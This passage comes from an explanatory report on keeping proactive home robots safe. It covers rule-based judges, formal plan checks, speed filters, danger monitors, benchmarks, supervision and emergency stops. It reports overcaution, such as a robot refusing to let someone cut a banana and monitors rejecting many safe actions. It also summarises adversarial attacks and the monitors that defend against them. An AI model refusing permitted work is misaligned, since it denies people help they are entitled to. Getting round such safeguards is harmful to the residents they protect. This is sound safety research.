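| Asimov's Three Laws | 370 | 85.1% | 65.1% | 75.1% |
| The Three Laws after ten rounds | 1,101 | 81.5% | 54.0% | 67.7% |
| 128 generated rules after ten rounds | 297,982 | 87.7% | 80.9% | 84.3% |

Amendment raised the average for the 32 generated rules from 68.7% to 80.6%, but that average includes an adversarial test in which the instructions tell the model to treat good as bad and bad as good while still obeying its constitution. The test shows how much of the safety comes from the rules rather than the model's own judgement. In an ordinary home, where nobody has tampered with the model, the scores without those instructions matter more. There, the amended rules scored 3.1 percentage points higher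 than no rules, and the unamended ones scored lower. Even the 3.1-point gain is uncertain, because the model without rules answered a slightly different and vaguer question.

Amending the Three Laws also made them worse. Sermanet and colleagues want people to review the rules before use, but the best constitution is about as long as a short novel, which makes it hard for a household to review and slow for a robot to use.

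A model can also apply a sensible rule badly. During a live demonstration, one model refused to let someone cut a banana because its constitution protected fragile items. The rules may conflict too. One generated constitution tells the robot to "maintain a safe and organized workspace", to respect other people's property, and to "obtain consent before performing any actions". The first rule supports putting the pill organiser away, and the other two count against it. If the model took the consent rule literally, the robot could never help without being asked.

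A semantic check also needs a readable plan. Such a plan is hard to find in *Helix 02*'s single network, but *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) describes a design that writes one out. One model lists steps, such as packing a rain jacket, and a second writes short notes on what it is about to do before turning each step into movement. A separate model could check those steps before the robot moves. Sermanet and colleagues propose running such a check on its own protected hardware. They have not built that system, but they had a second model review commands from a driving model that had already been tricked. With some constitutions, it judged every command correctly, though the test included only seven commands.

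### Newer versions of ASIMOV

*Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (2025) introduced ASIMOV-2.0, which adds tests of whether models can estimate how likely and how severe an injury is, respect the limits of a particular robot's body (such as a maximum load of 10 kg per arm), and recognise danger in video. Its questions draw on hospital injury reports and, according to *A Hazard-Informed Data Pipeline for Robotics Physical Safety* (2026), on limits derived from ISO standards.

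Google DeepMind (2026) announced another version, ASIMOV-Agentic, alongside its Gemini Robotics 2 models in July 2026. The model under test controls a robot's other software instead of only judging situations. Google DeepMind's *Evals* lists four abilities that the benchmark measures: refusing tasks that break operating limits, triggering a protective stop when hardware fails or a person comes too close, not giving the movement model tasks it probably can't do, and asking for help when an instruction or scene is unclear. Google's *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* claims "significant gains" in following safety instructions and in tests of human proximity.

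Asking for help could save the organiser if the model detected its uncertainty about why the box was on the table. But the ambiguity in this test is in an instruction or a scene, and both may be clear to a robot that has chosen its own chore.

### Checking the order of the steps

A language model may notice the hob on one occasion and miss it on another. A formal checker gives the same answer every time. It uses temporal logic, a notation for rules about what must hold over time. Each basic statement, such as "the hob is on", is true or false at every moment. Operators then combine the moments: $\mathbf{G}$ means "always" and $\mathbf{F}$ means "at some point from now on". The rule "never leave the hob on while no one is in the kitchen" becomes

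$$\mathbf{G}\,\neg(h \land \neg k)$$

where $h$ means that the hob is on, $k$ means that someone is in the kitchen, $\neg$ means "not" and $\land$ means "and". The checker works through the plan and updates both statements after each step.

| After step | Hob on ($h$) | Someone in the kitchen ($k$) | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Soup on the hob | Yes | Yes | Holds |
| 2. Plates in the dishwasher | Yes | Yes | Holds |
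| 3. Organiser in the cupboard | Yes | Yes | Holds |
| 4. Older resident leaves | Yes | No | Broken |

The checker rejects the plan and reports that step 4 breaks the rule. The planner can then move "turn the hob off" ahead of the wait. A check of the kitchen only at the end of the original plan would miss the problem, because the hob is off by then.

The checker knows that the older resident leaves at step 4 only because the plan waits for it. She could also walk out after step 2. If the checker allowed for that, it would never let the robot turn on the hob, since the robot can't promise that she will stay. A more practical rule gives the robot some time to react:

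$$\mathbf{G}\big((h \land \neg k) \rightarrow \mathbf{F}_{\le 30\,\mathrm{s}}\,\neg h\big)$$

If the hob is on and the kitchen is empty, the hob must be off within 30 seconds, so the robot has to stay close enough to reach it in time.

Translation into logic can also lose part of the meaning. A kitchen with only the grandchild in it satisfies both formulas, although leaving a small child alone with a hot hob is probably more dangerous than leaving the hob on in an empty room. The designer should have written "an adult" instead of "someone". Checking the plan against the formula would not reveal this mistake, because the formula itself is wrong.

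*Safe Task Completion via Graph-Based Planning for LLM-Powered Robots* (2026) compares several ways of stopping a robot from carrying out harmful instructions. One, RoboGuard, uses a language model to translate written rules into temporal logic for the current scene, then checks the robot's plan against the translated rules. The new method, RuleGraph, plans over a graph. All the methods used the same small language model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, on a 70-case benchmark.

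| Method | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| RuleGraph | 0% | 100% |
| A language model judging a single plan | 2.9% | 85.7% |
| SafePlan | 7.1% | 91.4% |
| RoboGuard | 10.0% | 72.9% |

RuleGraph also completed all 40 instructions in a separate set of safe ones, so its score doesn't come from refusing everything. These are good results, but they come from the method's developers, and no failures in 70 cases is still compatible with a true failure rate of about 4%. RoboGuard's result illustrates a risk of formal methods. Even with flawless logic, the checker will enforce the wrong thing if a small language model translates a rule badly or misdescribes the scene.

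### Limiting speed near people

The corrected plan still takes the robot past the older resident's chair. A safety filter is a separate controller that alters or blocks any movement that would break a safety limit, and it doesn't need information about the chore.

Many filters use a control barrier function, a quantity that is positive while the robot is safe and zero at the limit. If the robot must stay at least 0.5 m from a person, the function is $b = d - 0.5$, where $d$ is the distance between them in metres. The filter allows only movements that satisfy

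$$\frac{db}{dt} \ge -\alpha b$$

This means that $b$ may shrink, but more and more slowly as it approaches zero. The rate $\alpha$ sets how fast. If the person is still and the robot approaches at speed $v$, then $b$ falls at $v$ metres per second, so the condition becomes

$$v \le \alpha\,(d - 0.5)$$

With a rate of 1 per second, a robot 0.9 m from the older resident may approach her at no more than 0.4 m/s.

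| Distance from the person | Fastest permitted approach |
|---|---|
| 2.0 m | 1.5 m/s |
| 0.9 m | 0.4 m/s |
| 0.6 m | 0.1 m/s |
| 0.5 m | 0 |
| 0.4 m | The robot must back away at 0.1 m/s or more |

A robot moving at the limit halves its remaining distance to the margin about every 0.7 seconds and never crosses it. The filter normally picks the permitted movement closest to the one the robot's software generated. If the movement model outputs 0.6 m/s straight towards her chair, the filter cuts this to 0.4 m/s, but it does not change a sideways movement.

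Suppose a safety filter lets the gap between a robot and a person close at up to 0.4 m/s when they are 0.9 m apart. If she walks towards the robot at 0.3 m/s, the robot may add only 0.1 m/s. If she walks at 0.6 m/s, it has to retreat at 0.2 m/s, which it can't do with a fridge right behind it. If she is standing still 0.8 m away but the camera places her at 0.9 m, the filter permits 0.4 m/s instead of 0.3 m/s. Designers can widen the margin to cover such measurement errors. They need a more elaborate function for a heavy robot that takes time to brake, and a two-legged robot must also keep its balance while it slows down.

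The filter should not depend on a language model to detect people. Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* says the company's models stop work when they detect a person entering the robot's operating area, but warns that this is "not a guaranteed safety-rated system".

### Filters that know what the robot is holding

Keeping half a metre from people may be enough for a robot carrying a tea towel, but it seems too little for one carrying a pan of hot soup. A filter that uses object meaning would have a model identify what the robot is holding and choose limits to match. For the soup, it might widen the margin to 1 m and keep the pan level. For a bread knife, it could also keep the blade pointing away from people. At 0.9 m from a person, a robot that is allowed to approach at 0.4 m/s with the towel would have to back away at 0.1 m/s with the soup.

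The mathematics is the same as before, but the guarantee now depends on the model's label. If the model wrongly labels the pan as empty, the filter will work as designed but enforce the wrong margin. Using the widest margin whenever the model's confidence is low would be sensible, though it would slow the robot. In 2025, Sermanet and colleagues described work on connecting such models to low-level safety controllers as still in its early stages.

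A fixed margin can also block help that a person wants. If the older resident asks for her organiser, the robot has to come within 0.5 m to hand it over. The filter needs a separate rule for handovers, with a much lower speed and a limit on force.

### Training the movement model

A filter corrects a dangerous movement after the movement model has proposed it. Training could make the model less likely to propose it. Many robots now use a vision-language-action model, a neural network that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (Li, Yin and colleagues, 2026) explains that most of these models learn by imitating recorded demonstrations. The training rewards them for matching what the demonstrator did and has no separate term for danger. If nobody was sitting at the table in any of the demonstrations, the model has had no chance to learn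 how to move around someone sitting there.

Safety-constrained training adds a limit. The model learns to do as well as possible at the task while keeping the expected amount of danger within a budget:

$$\max_\theta J_{\text{task}}(\theta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_{\text{danger}}(\theta) \le \delta$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the network's adjustable numbers, $J_{\text{task}}$ for its average success, $J_{\text{danger}}$ for its average danger score, and $\delta$ for the budget. During training, each unsafe movement adds to the danger score. If the total goes over budget, the software increases the penalty for danger until the model moves more safely.

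The budget is an average, so it allows some accidents. If it is one unsafe contact in 1,000 chores, a robot that does 20 chores a day is allowed one about every 50 days. The robot could also stay within budget by being very careful around the partner, who is always there, and less careful around the grandchild, who rarely is. Designers therefore still need a filter on the finished robot, especially because later training can weaken what the model has learned. Li and colleagues list safety-aware training and a unified design for safety checks during operation among the field's open problems.

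### Spotting danger as it happens

Even a good plan can go wrong halfway through, for example if soup starts to spill over the side of the pan. A monitor checks the robot's camera feed for danger and raises an alarm. *HomeSafe-Bench* (Pu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested how well current models do this, using 438 short videos of household robots doing something dangerous. Some came from a physics simulator and the rest from a video generator, and people discarded clips that broke the laws of physics.

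For each video, people marked when the danger first became visible, when it became too late to prevent the harm, and when the harm occurred. A monitor gets full marks if it raises an alarm after the danger becomes visible and at least 0.2 seconds before it is too late to prevent the harm. Pu and colleagues tested 16 models and their own system, HD-Guard, in which a small model monitors continuously and passes uncertain cases to a larger one.

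| Monitor | Raised an alarm at some point | Alarm before any danger was visible | Alarm in the ideal period |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3.5-8B | 97.0% | 53.9% | 22.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 93.6% | 66.9% | 14.8% |
| HD-Guard | 86.5% | 24.9% | 15.1% |
| GPT-5.1 | 75.1% | 37.9% | 13.9% |

The scores in the first column are high, but every video contains a danger, so a monitor that always raised the alarm would score 100%. The test also can't measure how often a monitor would interrupt a safe chore. The number of early alarms suggests that it would do so often, in which case a household would soon switch it off.

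HD-Guard takes 3.1 seconds to respond on average. Pu and colleagues argue that its tendency to react early makes up for this delay, but an alarm raised before any danger is visible may be false. In 3.1 seconds, a robot moving at 0.4 m/s travels 1.24 m, so it could reach the older resident from 0.9 m away before HD-Guard responds. A monitor like this might detect a saucepan handle sticking out over the edge of the hob, but it can't replace the filter.

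A separate layer of checks adds less protection than it seems to. If a plan judge, a filter and a monitor each missed one danger in ten, and their mistakes were unrelated, all three would miss only one danger in 1,000. But all three may rely on the same camera. If steam on the lens hides an older resident 2% of the time, they can fail together at least 20 times as often.

### Dangerous orders and harmless chores

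A benchmark can test safety by giving the robot a dangerous instruction or by hiding a danger in an ordinary chore. Early tests mostly used dangerous instructions. In SafeAgentBench (Yin and colleagues, 2024), the agent has to recognise unsafe instructions and refuse them. *CAPSafe* (Farag, Stoyanchev and colleagues, 2026) reports that SafeAgentBench's tasks need about three steps and its scenes contain about four objects. The 70 cases used to test RuleGraph also involve attempts to make a robot do harm. Refusal is useful if someone tells the robot to throw a bread knife, but it doesn't help much with clearing a table, where the chore is harmless and the danger lies in how the robot does it.

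*IS-Bench* (Lu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tests that second kind of danger. Its 161 simulated household scenarios contain 388 hazards, some of which appear only as the robot works. For example, an agent asked to put an apple on a plate may discover only on opening the cupboard that the plate is dirty. The agent sees the room through simulated cameras and chooses one action at a time. Software checks each safety condition when it matters, so washing the plate after putting the apple on it doesn't count. The hob rule applies here too, so the agent must turn off a stove after using it.

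Lu and colleagues tested 16 models with different amounts of help, from a general reminder to consider hazards, to an instruction to list the dangers before planning, to the exact safety conditions.

| Model | Finished the task, general reminder | Finished safely, general reminder | Finished safely, listing dangers first | Finished safely, given the conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 81.3% | 33.8% | 33.8% | 67.5% |
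| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.8% | 42.5% | 52.5% | 58.8% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 76.3% | 38.8% | 33.8% | 66.3% |

With only a general reminder, these models finished most tasks but broke a safety condition in about half or more of those. Listing the dangers first made them more careful, but GPT-4o then finished far fewer tasks (53.8%). Lu and colleagues conclude that the models mostly fail to notice dangers, since they did much better once they knew what to avoid. The models were worst at precautions that had to come before a risky step. With a general reminder, Gemini 2.5 Pro met 30% of these, compared with 91% of the conditions that applied afterwards, such as turning off the stove. An agent can remember turning on a stove, but it has to look around to notice an oil bottle beside the burner.

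CAPSafe gives the model a complete written description of the room, so the model doesn't need to look and any mistake comes from its reasoning. In the first part, the model judges whether each of 1,000 single actions is safe, and half of them are. In the second, it plans 243 household tasks, such as boiling a potato, in rooms with an average of 96 objects and 12 possible hazards. A text-based simulator carries out each plan and checks for danger before every action and again at the end. Farag and colleagues tested nine models with several kinds of prompt. The most helpful prompts included examples of safe plans, written guidelines and sometimes an instruction to review the plan for hazards.

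| Model | Single actions judged correctly | Safe and successful plans, basic prompt | Safe and successful plans, best prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88.2% | 35.8% | 78.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 87.5% | 25.9% | 63.8% |
| GPT-5 mini | 90.7% | 25.1% | 53.1% |
| Qwen3-32B | 92.6% | 15.6% | 31.3% |

Qwen3-32B was the best of the nine models at judging single actions but one of the weaker planners. Part of the gap arises because a plan can contain several dangers. The model recognised 91.8% of unsafe actions, so if its mistakes were independent, it would catch all the dangers in a plan with five of them only about 65% of the time. Most of the remaining gap is probably because judging a proposed action is easier than remembering to look for dangers while planning the rest of the task.

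False alarms also add up over a long plan. Gemini 3 Pro recognised 99.2% of unsafe actions but wrongly rejected 22.7% of safe ones. If it checked a harmless 20-step plan one action at a time, and made independent mistakes at that rate, it would approve the whole plan less than 1% of the time. Everyday actions are probably easier to judge than the varied examples in CAPSafe, but designers should measure both missed dangers and false alarms over whole chores.

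These scores should improve as newer models replace the ones tested. Better scores still wouldn't show whether a robot is safe when it acts without being asked, because none of these benchmarks lets it choose its own goal. In SafeAgentBench, IS-Bench and CAPSafe, the testers set the task. In ASIMOV, the model judges an action that somebody else has proposed, and in HomeSafe-Bench, it only watches. ASIMOV-Agentic gives the model more control but still measures how it handles tasks it has been given. IS-Bench also doesn't simulate human activity, so it can't test what happens when someone needs an object that the robot has moved. Tests that leave the robot more choice, such as *Housekeep*, measure how well it tidies but not whether it does so safely.

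### A safe plan that nobody wants

If the planner corrects everything the checks found, the robot will turn the hob off before the older resident leaves, keep the soup a metre away from her and slow down near her chair. Step 3 will be unchanged, so the robot will still put the organiser in the cupboard.

Each check could let a robot put a medicine organiser in a cupboard and shut the door. A model that judges the plan's meaning may well rate it as safe because it keeps medicine away from a visiting child. The formal checker has no rule about the organiser. The safety filter detects only a light box moving slowly, well away from anybody. CAPSafe would even count an open cupboard as a hazard, so the robot would score better for closing it with the tablets inside.

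The checks also stop when the table is clean, long before the older resident looks for her tablets. One of ASIMOV's injury questions describes a 68-year-old woman who fetches a chair because she can't reach the top shelf of her closet. The model has to judge whether she should stand on the very edge of the chair, but the question doesn't cover how the thing she wants got onto that shelf.

A designer who knew why the organiser was on the table could protect it with a formula:

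$$\mathbf{G}\,(\text{breakfast} \rightarrow \text{organiser in view})$$

The checker would then reject step 3. But somebody has to know that she relies on seeing the organiser, and the checker can't discover this by examining the plan. The facts about the household needed to write that rule would also have given the planner a reason to leave the organiser alone.

The robot's software should therefore first check that the residents permit every part of the plan, including each object the robot intends to move, and only then check for danger. If step 3 fails the first check, the robot should abandon that step, even if it could carry the box safely. A long record of passing the danger checks is also no reason to relax the permissions, since the robot could build up that record by safely hiding the organiser every day.

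## Supervising and stopping the robot

A robot that chooses its own chores is most useful when nobody has to watch it. Patel and Chernova expect such robots to do laundry, tidying and cooking while people are away or occupied, so oversight has to work for residents who are out, asleep or busy. Residents can set limits before the robot acts or reverse its work afterwards. If they are nearby, they can also interrupt it, for example by telling it to stop when they see it carrying a pill organiser to the cupboard.

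### Before the robot acts

A preview is a list of what the robot intends to do, ideally with a picture of where each object will end up. If the older resident reads at bedtime that the robot will put her organiser in the cupboard at seven, she can cancel the move. If the list only says "tidy kitchen, 7:00", she won't know that the organiser is going to be moved. Previews also go out of date, because the robot can't know at bedtime what will be on the table in the morning. The robot should make only the moves on the list, or show a new list and wait before acting.

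A no-go zone is an area that the robot may not enter. 1X offers these zones for its NEO robot, but SMARTmania's *Žehlení, zalévání i úklid* points out that a robot kept out of the bathroom can't clean it either. Zones protect places rather than objects, so a family that wants the robot to wipe the kitchen table can't protect the organiser by closing off the kitchen. A much smaller zone might work better, such as a tray whose contents the robot must never touch. The older resident could protect something by putting it on the tray, without opening an app, but she would have to remember to do it.

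Quiet hours keep the robot still at night, when it could wake people or get in the way of someone walking to the bathroom in the dark. They also shift its work to times when everyone is out, which makes collisions less likely but leaves nobody there to object to what it moves. A household could let the robot vacuum while the home is empty, but move belongings only when their owner is at home and awake.

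### While the robot works

A robot can use lights, speech or a pause before it reaches for something to signal what it is about to do. A resident who is asleep or in another room misses these signals, and a spoken warning doesn't help someone who can't hear it. The signals may also describe the movement but not its effect. If the robot says "Clearing the table", the older resident doesn't learn that it is about to put her organiser out of sight.

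If someone says "leave that" while a robot is carrying a box to a cupboard, and the robot simply freezes, the box stays in its gripper. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (Ding, Cui and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar problem in a small industrial work cell, where an interruption during handling may leave the object in an uncertain position. A home robot therefore needs one response that ends its movement and another that puts the object back and abandons the chore. Nobody should have to remember the difference in an emergency, so "stop" should always end the movement, and the robot can then ask whether to put the object back.

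### Logs and undo

The robot can log each unrequested move with the time, the reason and pictures from before and after. With one-step undo, a resident taps an entry and the robot reverses that move. The robot can return a jigsaw that it slid onto another table, but it cannot restore one that it broke up and boxed.

Undoing a robot's action can put an object back, but it can't reverse a missed dose of medicine. Suppose the robot puts the pill organiser away at 7 a.m., the older resident has breakfast at 8 a.m., and her partner reads the log at 7 p.m. He taps "undo" and the organiser is back on the table within a minute, but this is 11 hours after she should have taken her tablets. He can at least see from the log that the organiser was in the cupboard at breakfast, which gives him a reason to check whether she took them.

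When nobody is watching, the robot should therefore make only moves that somebody will notice before they can do harm. Moving towels at noon may meet this condition if the person who uses them reads the log when they get home. Patel and Chernova say that planning methods for proactive robots still need several abilities, including distinguishing reversible actions from irreversible or wasteful ones. Even a robot that did this perfectly could still do harm here, because moving the organiser to the cupboard is reversible but could cause harm before anybody notices.

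Undoing an action gets harder as later changes build up. If the robot moved towels off a shelf on Tuesday, that shelf may be full by Friday. The robot should treat a request to undo an old action as a new chore and show a preview first.

Pictures make a log quicker to check, but they create a record of what is inside drawers and cupboards. If only an older resident's partner has the app, the partner can see what is in the resident's bedside drawer without opening it. Cropping each picture to the object that moved and showing the log entry only to that object's owner would both help protect privacy. Deleting pictures early would also help, but it could destroy evidence that a family needs after an accident.

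### What supervision costs

Suppose the robot takes 40 unrequested actions a day and asks about 15% of them. At 20 seconds per answer, its six questions take two minutes a day. Reading the log takes another three minutes and 20 seconds if a resident spends five seconds on each of the 40 entries.

Whether five minutes and 20 seconds of supervision is a lot depends on how much time the robot saves. If each move spares someone 10 seconds of work, the total saving is six minutes and 40 seconds, and supervision uses up 80% of it. If each move spares 30 seconds, supervision uses up 27%. The person who saves time may also not be the one who supervises. For example, the partner may do less tidying while the older resident answers the questions.

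Patel and Chernova also count monitoring an untrusted robot as a burden. A trial that measures the housework saved but not the time spent checking would overstate the robot's benefit.

A shorter log would help. If it showed only new kinds of move, it might list five of the 40 and take 25 seconds to read. But it would omit the organiser the second time the robot moved it to the cupboard, so the log should also show every move that involves something a resident depends on.

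### When saying yes becomes a habit

People who approve six moves a day may stop listening to the questions. Hospital doctors similarly override many of the drug warnings that prescribing software shows them, often rightly, because many of the warnings don't matter for the patient concerned. A robot that is usually right could encourage the same habit. If 95% of its proposals are good, six questions a day include a bad one about every three days. If 99% are good, a bad one comes about every 17 days, so residents get less practice at saying no as the robot improves.

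The effect on the value of asking can be large. As before, $p$ is the probability that the resident wants the move, $b$ the benefit, $c$ the harm of a mistake and $k$ the burden of asking. If she gives an automatic yes a fraction $h$ of the time and otherwise answers correctly, asking is worth

$$pb - (1-p)\,h\,c - k$$

If $p = 0.9$, $b = 1$, $c = 50$ and $k = 0.2$ for moving the jigsaw, asking is worth 0.7 when she always answers attentively. This value falls to zero when 14% of her answers are automatic, and above that percentage the robot should leave the jigsaw alone without asking.

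Designers could look for signs that people are agreeing out of habit, such as saying yes before the robot has finished speaking. They could also word questions so that "yes" isn't an answer, for example "Where should the jigsaw go, or shall I leave it?" Such questions take longer to answer, so the robot would have to ask fewer of them.

### How people react to unrequested help

Lee, Seo and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Equitable Robotic Furnishing Agents for Aging-in-Place*, interviewed four adults in their seventies and eighties about robotic furniture that could help them keep living at home. The first interviews covered daily routines. One participant kept medication within sight and reach, much as the older resident does with her organiser. Another left empty snack items in view to confirm what had been eaten, and a tidying robot would probably treat those as rubbish.

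In the second round, the same four people watched short videos of a cabinet with motorised drawers and a cart that carries things, then talked through situations such as looking for something or taking medicine. They often asked for confirmation before a drawer closed or the furniture moved, and they wanted to know what the furniture would do and why. One wanted to adjust the drawers' speed to avoid being startled.

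They welcomed initiative in some situations. All four wanted the cart to come unasked when both their hands were full and thought reminders about medicine would be useful. Two wanted the medicine drawer to open at the right time. In other situations they preferred the furniture to wait for a request, and one wanted the cart to come over to serve as a seat only when asked.

Four people's reactions to videos are weak evidence about older adults in general. They also can't show whether people who ask for confirmation would still want it or pay attention to it after two months of living with the furniture. But the study suggests that one setting for initiative won't suit every situation, even for one person.

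Other research is more favourable to robots that step in. Arreghini, Iani and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Human-Robot Collaboration*, asked 18 people to build a seven-layer coloured tower from memory under three conditions: alone, with a robot that helped on request, and with a robot that delivered bricks and pointed out errors unasked. Of the participants, 67% liked the proactive robot best and 78% judged it the most useful, even though the task took longer with robot assistance. Time saved can therefore understate, as well as overstate, what people value in a robot.

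Some people also find it hard to ask for help. In *Analyzing Reluctance to Ask for Help When Cooperating With Robots* (2025), participants in an assembly task wasted time or made mistakes because they hesitated to ask, and two never finished. Still, 14 of the 20 preferred asking a human helper to having one step in unasked. When the helper was artificial, 11 liked the idea of asking and 11 liked being helped unasked, so at least two liked both. Some participants worried that unrequested help from a robot would be intrusive. Their suggestions included a light to show when the system was active and an assurance that it wasn't recording them or tracking their performance.

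The researchers set the task in both experiments, so the helper could know what the participant was trying to do. The results support initiative when a person's goal is obvious, as when someone comes through the door with both arms full, but they are much weaker support for a robot that rearranges the kitchen while its owner is asleep.

### Remote operators

A company can also supply the supervisor. When an owner wants the NEO robot to do a chore it hasn't learned, a 1X employee in the United States, called an expert, can guide it remotely. According to SMARTmania, the owner has to schedule the session and then give the expert access by voice or phone. The Jerusalem Post reports that owners can also specify which tasks the expert will perform. During the session, the rings of light in place of the robot's ears change colour. The expert wears a virtual-reality headset and sees the home through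 two wide-angle cameras at about adult eye level.

1X promises to blur people in the picture, but blurring a face doesn't hide a letter on the table or the tablets in an organiser. NEO's owner can also operate it from anywhere in the world, through an app and a headset, so the partner could look around the living room while he was away. SMARTmania describes the coloured rings only as a sign that an expert is in control, so they may not light up when the partner is. The older resident should get a signal whenever anyone operates the robot remotely, and be able to refuse.

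Tau Robotics rents out cleaning robots in San Francisco. An operator and the robot's software control it together throughout the visit. KTVU's *Robot house cleaning service is being offered in this Bay Area city* describes Tau's terms. The operator sees live video from cameras on the robot's head and both wrists. Supervisors and support staff can view the footage after a complaint or a safety problem, and Tau's engineers and data contractors also have access. Customers can't opt out of recording, and Tau trains its models on the footage without blurring faces. Tau says it has disabled the microphones. By contrast, owners of 1X's NEO robot can forbid the company to use their data to improve it.

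People who agree to let a robot collect data can't be sure who will see the pictures. SMARTmania reports that in 2020, development versions of a Roomba vacuum cleaner photographed testers' homes, and temporary workers in Venezuela labelled the images. Some workers shared pictures, including one of a woman on the toilet, in closed social media groups. The testers had consented to the collection, and the companies involved said the sharing broke their contracts.

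In return for this loss of privacy, a household gets someone to watch the robot's movements. CBS News reports that Tau's technicians try to keep people and robots from getting too close to each other. They don't prevent every mistake. Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Tests Humanoid Robot Cleaning Service in San Francisco* (2026) reports that the robot left taps dripping and knocked over items on a reporter's second visit. On the first visit, it stalled repeatedly, which Tau's cofounder Cornelia Weinzierl blamed on heat shutting down the remote operator's equipment. A robot that depends on an operator needs to respond safely when it loses contact with them.

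Weinzierl said that the robot can already vacuum and mop without human help, and Tau hopes to phase out its technicians around 2028 or 2029. A company could still keep a few people to answer the robots' questions. If each robot asked six questions a day and each took 20 seconds to answer, one employee could cover 20 homes in 40 minutes a day. This would cost little and spare residents the interruptions. But the employee wouldn't know why the organiser was on the table and might well approve putting it in the cupboard. Remote staff can reasonably judge whether a robot is about to hit somebody, but questions about belongings should go to the residents.

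### Why cutting power is not a safe stop

The usual way to stop a machine in an emergency is to cut its power. This is safe for ordinary machines such as a robot vacuum cleaner, which stays where it is. But a two-legged robot keeps its balance by constantly adjusting its joints, so without power it falls. If NEO, which weighs 30 kg, fell beside a woman with a walking frame, the emergency stop could injure her. Ding and colleagues call this problem the fail-passive gap. IEEE (2025) points out that most robot standards are written for machines that are fixed in place or stable on their own.

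A controlled stop for a walking robot goes roughly as follows.

1. The robot abandons its chore but keeps its motors powered.
2. If both feet are on the floor, it slows down. If one foot is in the air, it first has to put that foot where it can catch the body's remaining motion.
3. It holds a balanced standing position and stays there until a person resets it.

Braking too hard can tip the robot over, so stopping as fast as possible isn't always safest. The balancing software must also keep running after the stop, for as long as the robot is standing.

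Ding and colleagues at Siemens tested whether a Unitree G1 humanoid would stop safely when it lost communications. They cut its communications in four ways, three times each, and it reached a balanced standstill within 0.5 to 1.3 seconds every time. Having no falls in 12 trials is encouraging, but still compatible with a true failure rate of about 22%. They also estimated that the robot could take 1.1 seconds to stop after someone crossed a light barrier. The standard for placing such barriers assumes that a person walks at 1.6 metres per second, so the barrier would have to be at least 1.76 metres from the danger, before any further allowances, and few kitchens have that much room.

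They don't claim that the whole system is certifiable. In a comparable conventional system, two monitored switches cut the power, and engineers can calculate that these fail dangerously about 1.45 times per billion hours. Nobody has established such a rate for the G1's balancing software.

A moving robot cannot always stop upright. Long, Abbeel and colleagues (2026), in *Humanoid Safe Stop via Learned Stoppability Value*, trained one controller to bring a G1 humanoid to a standstill and two networks to estimate whether it would succeed. The robot tries to stop upright only if both estimates have been favourable over the last few readings. Otherwise it enters a damping mode, in which the joints resist movement as the robot goes down. In simulation, the stopping controller succeeded from 96.4% of 179,650 starting positions taken from recordings of human movement. Many of those movements were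 probably more vigorous than housework, but a fall in even 1% of stops would be a serious risk for a frail person standing nearby.

A safe posture also depends on what the robot is carrying and where it is. The fallback in *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots* (2026) is to stand with both feet on the ground and both arms raised alongside the body. A robot that did this while holding a pan of soup could pour it over somebody. Tau's safety mode makes the robot lie on the floor, according to CBS News. It can't fall from there, but a robot four and a half feet long lying in a hallway would block the older resident's way to the bathroom.

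This is a good reason for a household like hers to choose a robot with a wide, heavy wheeled base, which stays upright without power. Its arm would still need brakes to keep it from dropping what it was holding.

### Who can stop it

Anyone the robot could hurt should be able to stop it, whether or not they own it. An app on the owner's phone doesn't help anyone else in the room. If a Tau robot's microphones are off, someone who shouts "stop" depends on the operator noticing them on camera. To press a button on the robot's body, a person has to reach towards a machine that may be about to fall. The older resident could wear a stop button on a cord around her neck, like an emergency alarm, and use her voice when both hands are on her walking frame. Lee and colleagues recommend checking that such systems work for people with mobility aids and different speech patterns, and providing another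 way to give commands when speech recognition fails.

A grandchild will probably press the stop button for fun, which usually delays the robot's tidying by a few minutes. But if the robot is steadying someone, it should hold still without letting go, and if it has left the hob on, it should alert an adult.

Restarting the robot needs stricter rules than stopping it. In Ding and colleagues' work cell, the robot can't move again until an operator has acknowledged the stop. At home, an adult in the room should acknowledge it after looking at what happened, rather than the partner on his phone at work. If the older resident stopped the robot because it was handling her things, it shouldn't resume that chore after a restart unless she agrees.

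A guest may not have the app or know the robot's name, so the plain word "stop" should work in any voice. Guests also bring things the robot has never seen, such as a handbag with medicine in it. A robot that leaves unfamiliar objects alone would protect these belongings without the guest having to do anything.

In a care home, staff may control the robot even though its actions mainly affect residents. Six questions a day for each of 30 residents would take an hour of staff time, so staff would be tempted to answer for the residents or switch the questions off. They would have a similar reason to disable residents' stop buttons if stops delayed the cleaning. But a resident's room is her home, and she should be able to stop the robot there and decide what it does with her belongings. If she has dementia and refuses a clean she agreed to an hour earlier, the robot can come back later. Someone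 who can't speak or press a button may still push the robot's arm away, and the robot should treat that as a refusal.

Staff will occasionally need to overrule a resident, for example if the resident has stopped the robot and it is blocking the door during a fire. The robot should log each override with the reason. A relative or an independent advocate should review the log so that staff are not checking their own decisions.

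## Testing the robot and arguing that it is safe enough

A household that lets a robot act while nobody is watching depends heavily on earlier tests. The cheapest kind uses recordings. Researchers log where people put things over several weeks, hide some of the days from the robot's software, and score how well it predicts where things were put on those days. This offline evaluation works well when predictions don't affect what happens next, as with weather forecasts. But a robot that acts on its predictions changes the home, and residents may then do things that are not in the recording.

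### Why recordings overstate performance

Patel and Chernova point out that offline evaluation assumes that the robot only meets situations like those in the recording and that people's goals stay the same whatever the robot does.

Suppose the robot wrongly puts the older resident's cereal bowl in the sink. In a recording, the bowl is back on the table at the next step, because that is where she really left it. In a home, it is still in the sink. The kitchen now looks less like the ones the robot learned from, so its next guess is more likely to be wrong. Patel and Chernova model this by giving the robot a starting error rate $\varepsilon_0$ that rises by $k$ with every error. After $S = (1-\varepsilon_0)/k$ errors, the robot gets everything wrong. They prove that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, it has reached that point by step

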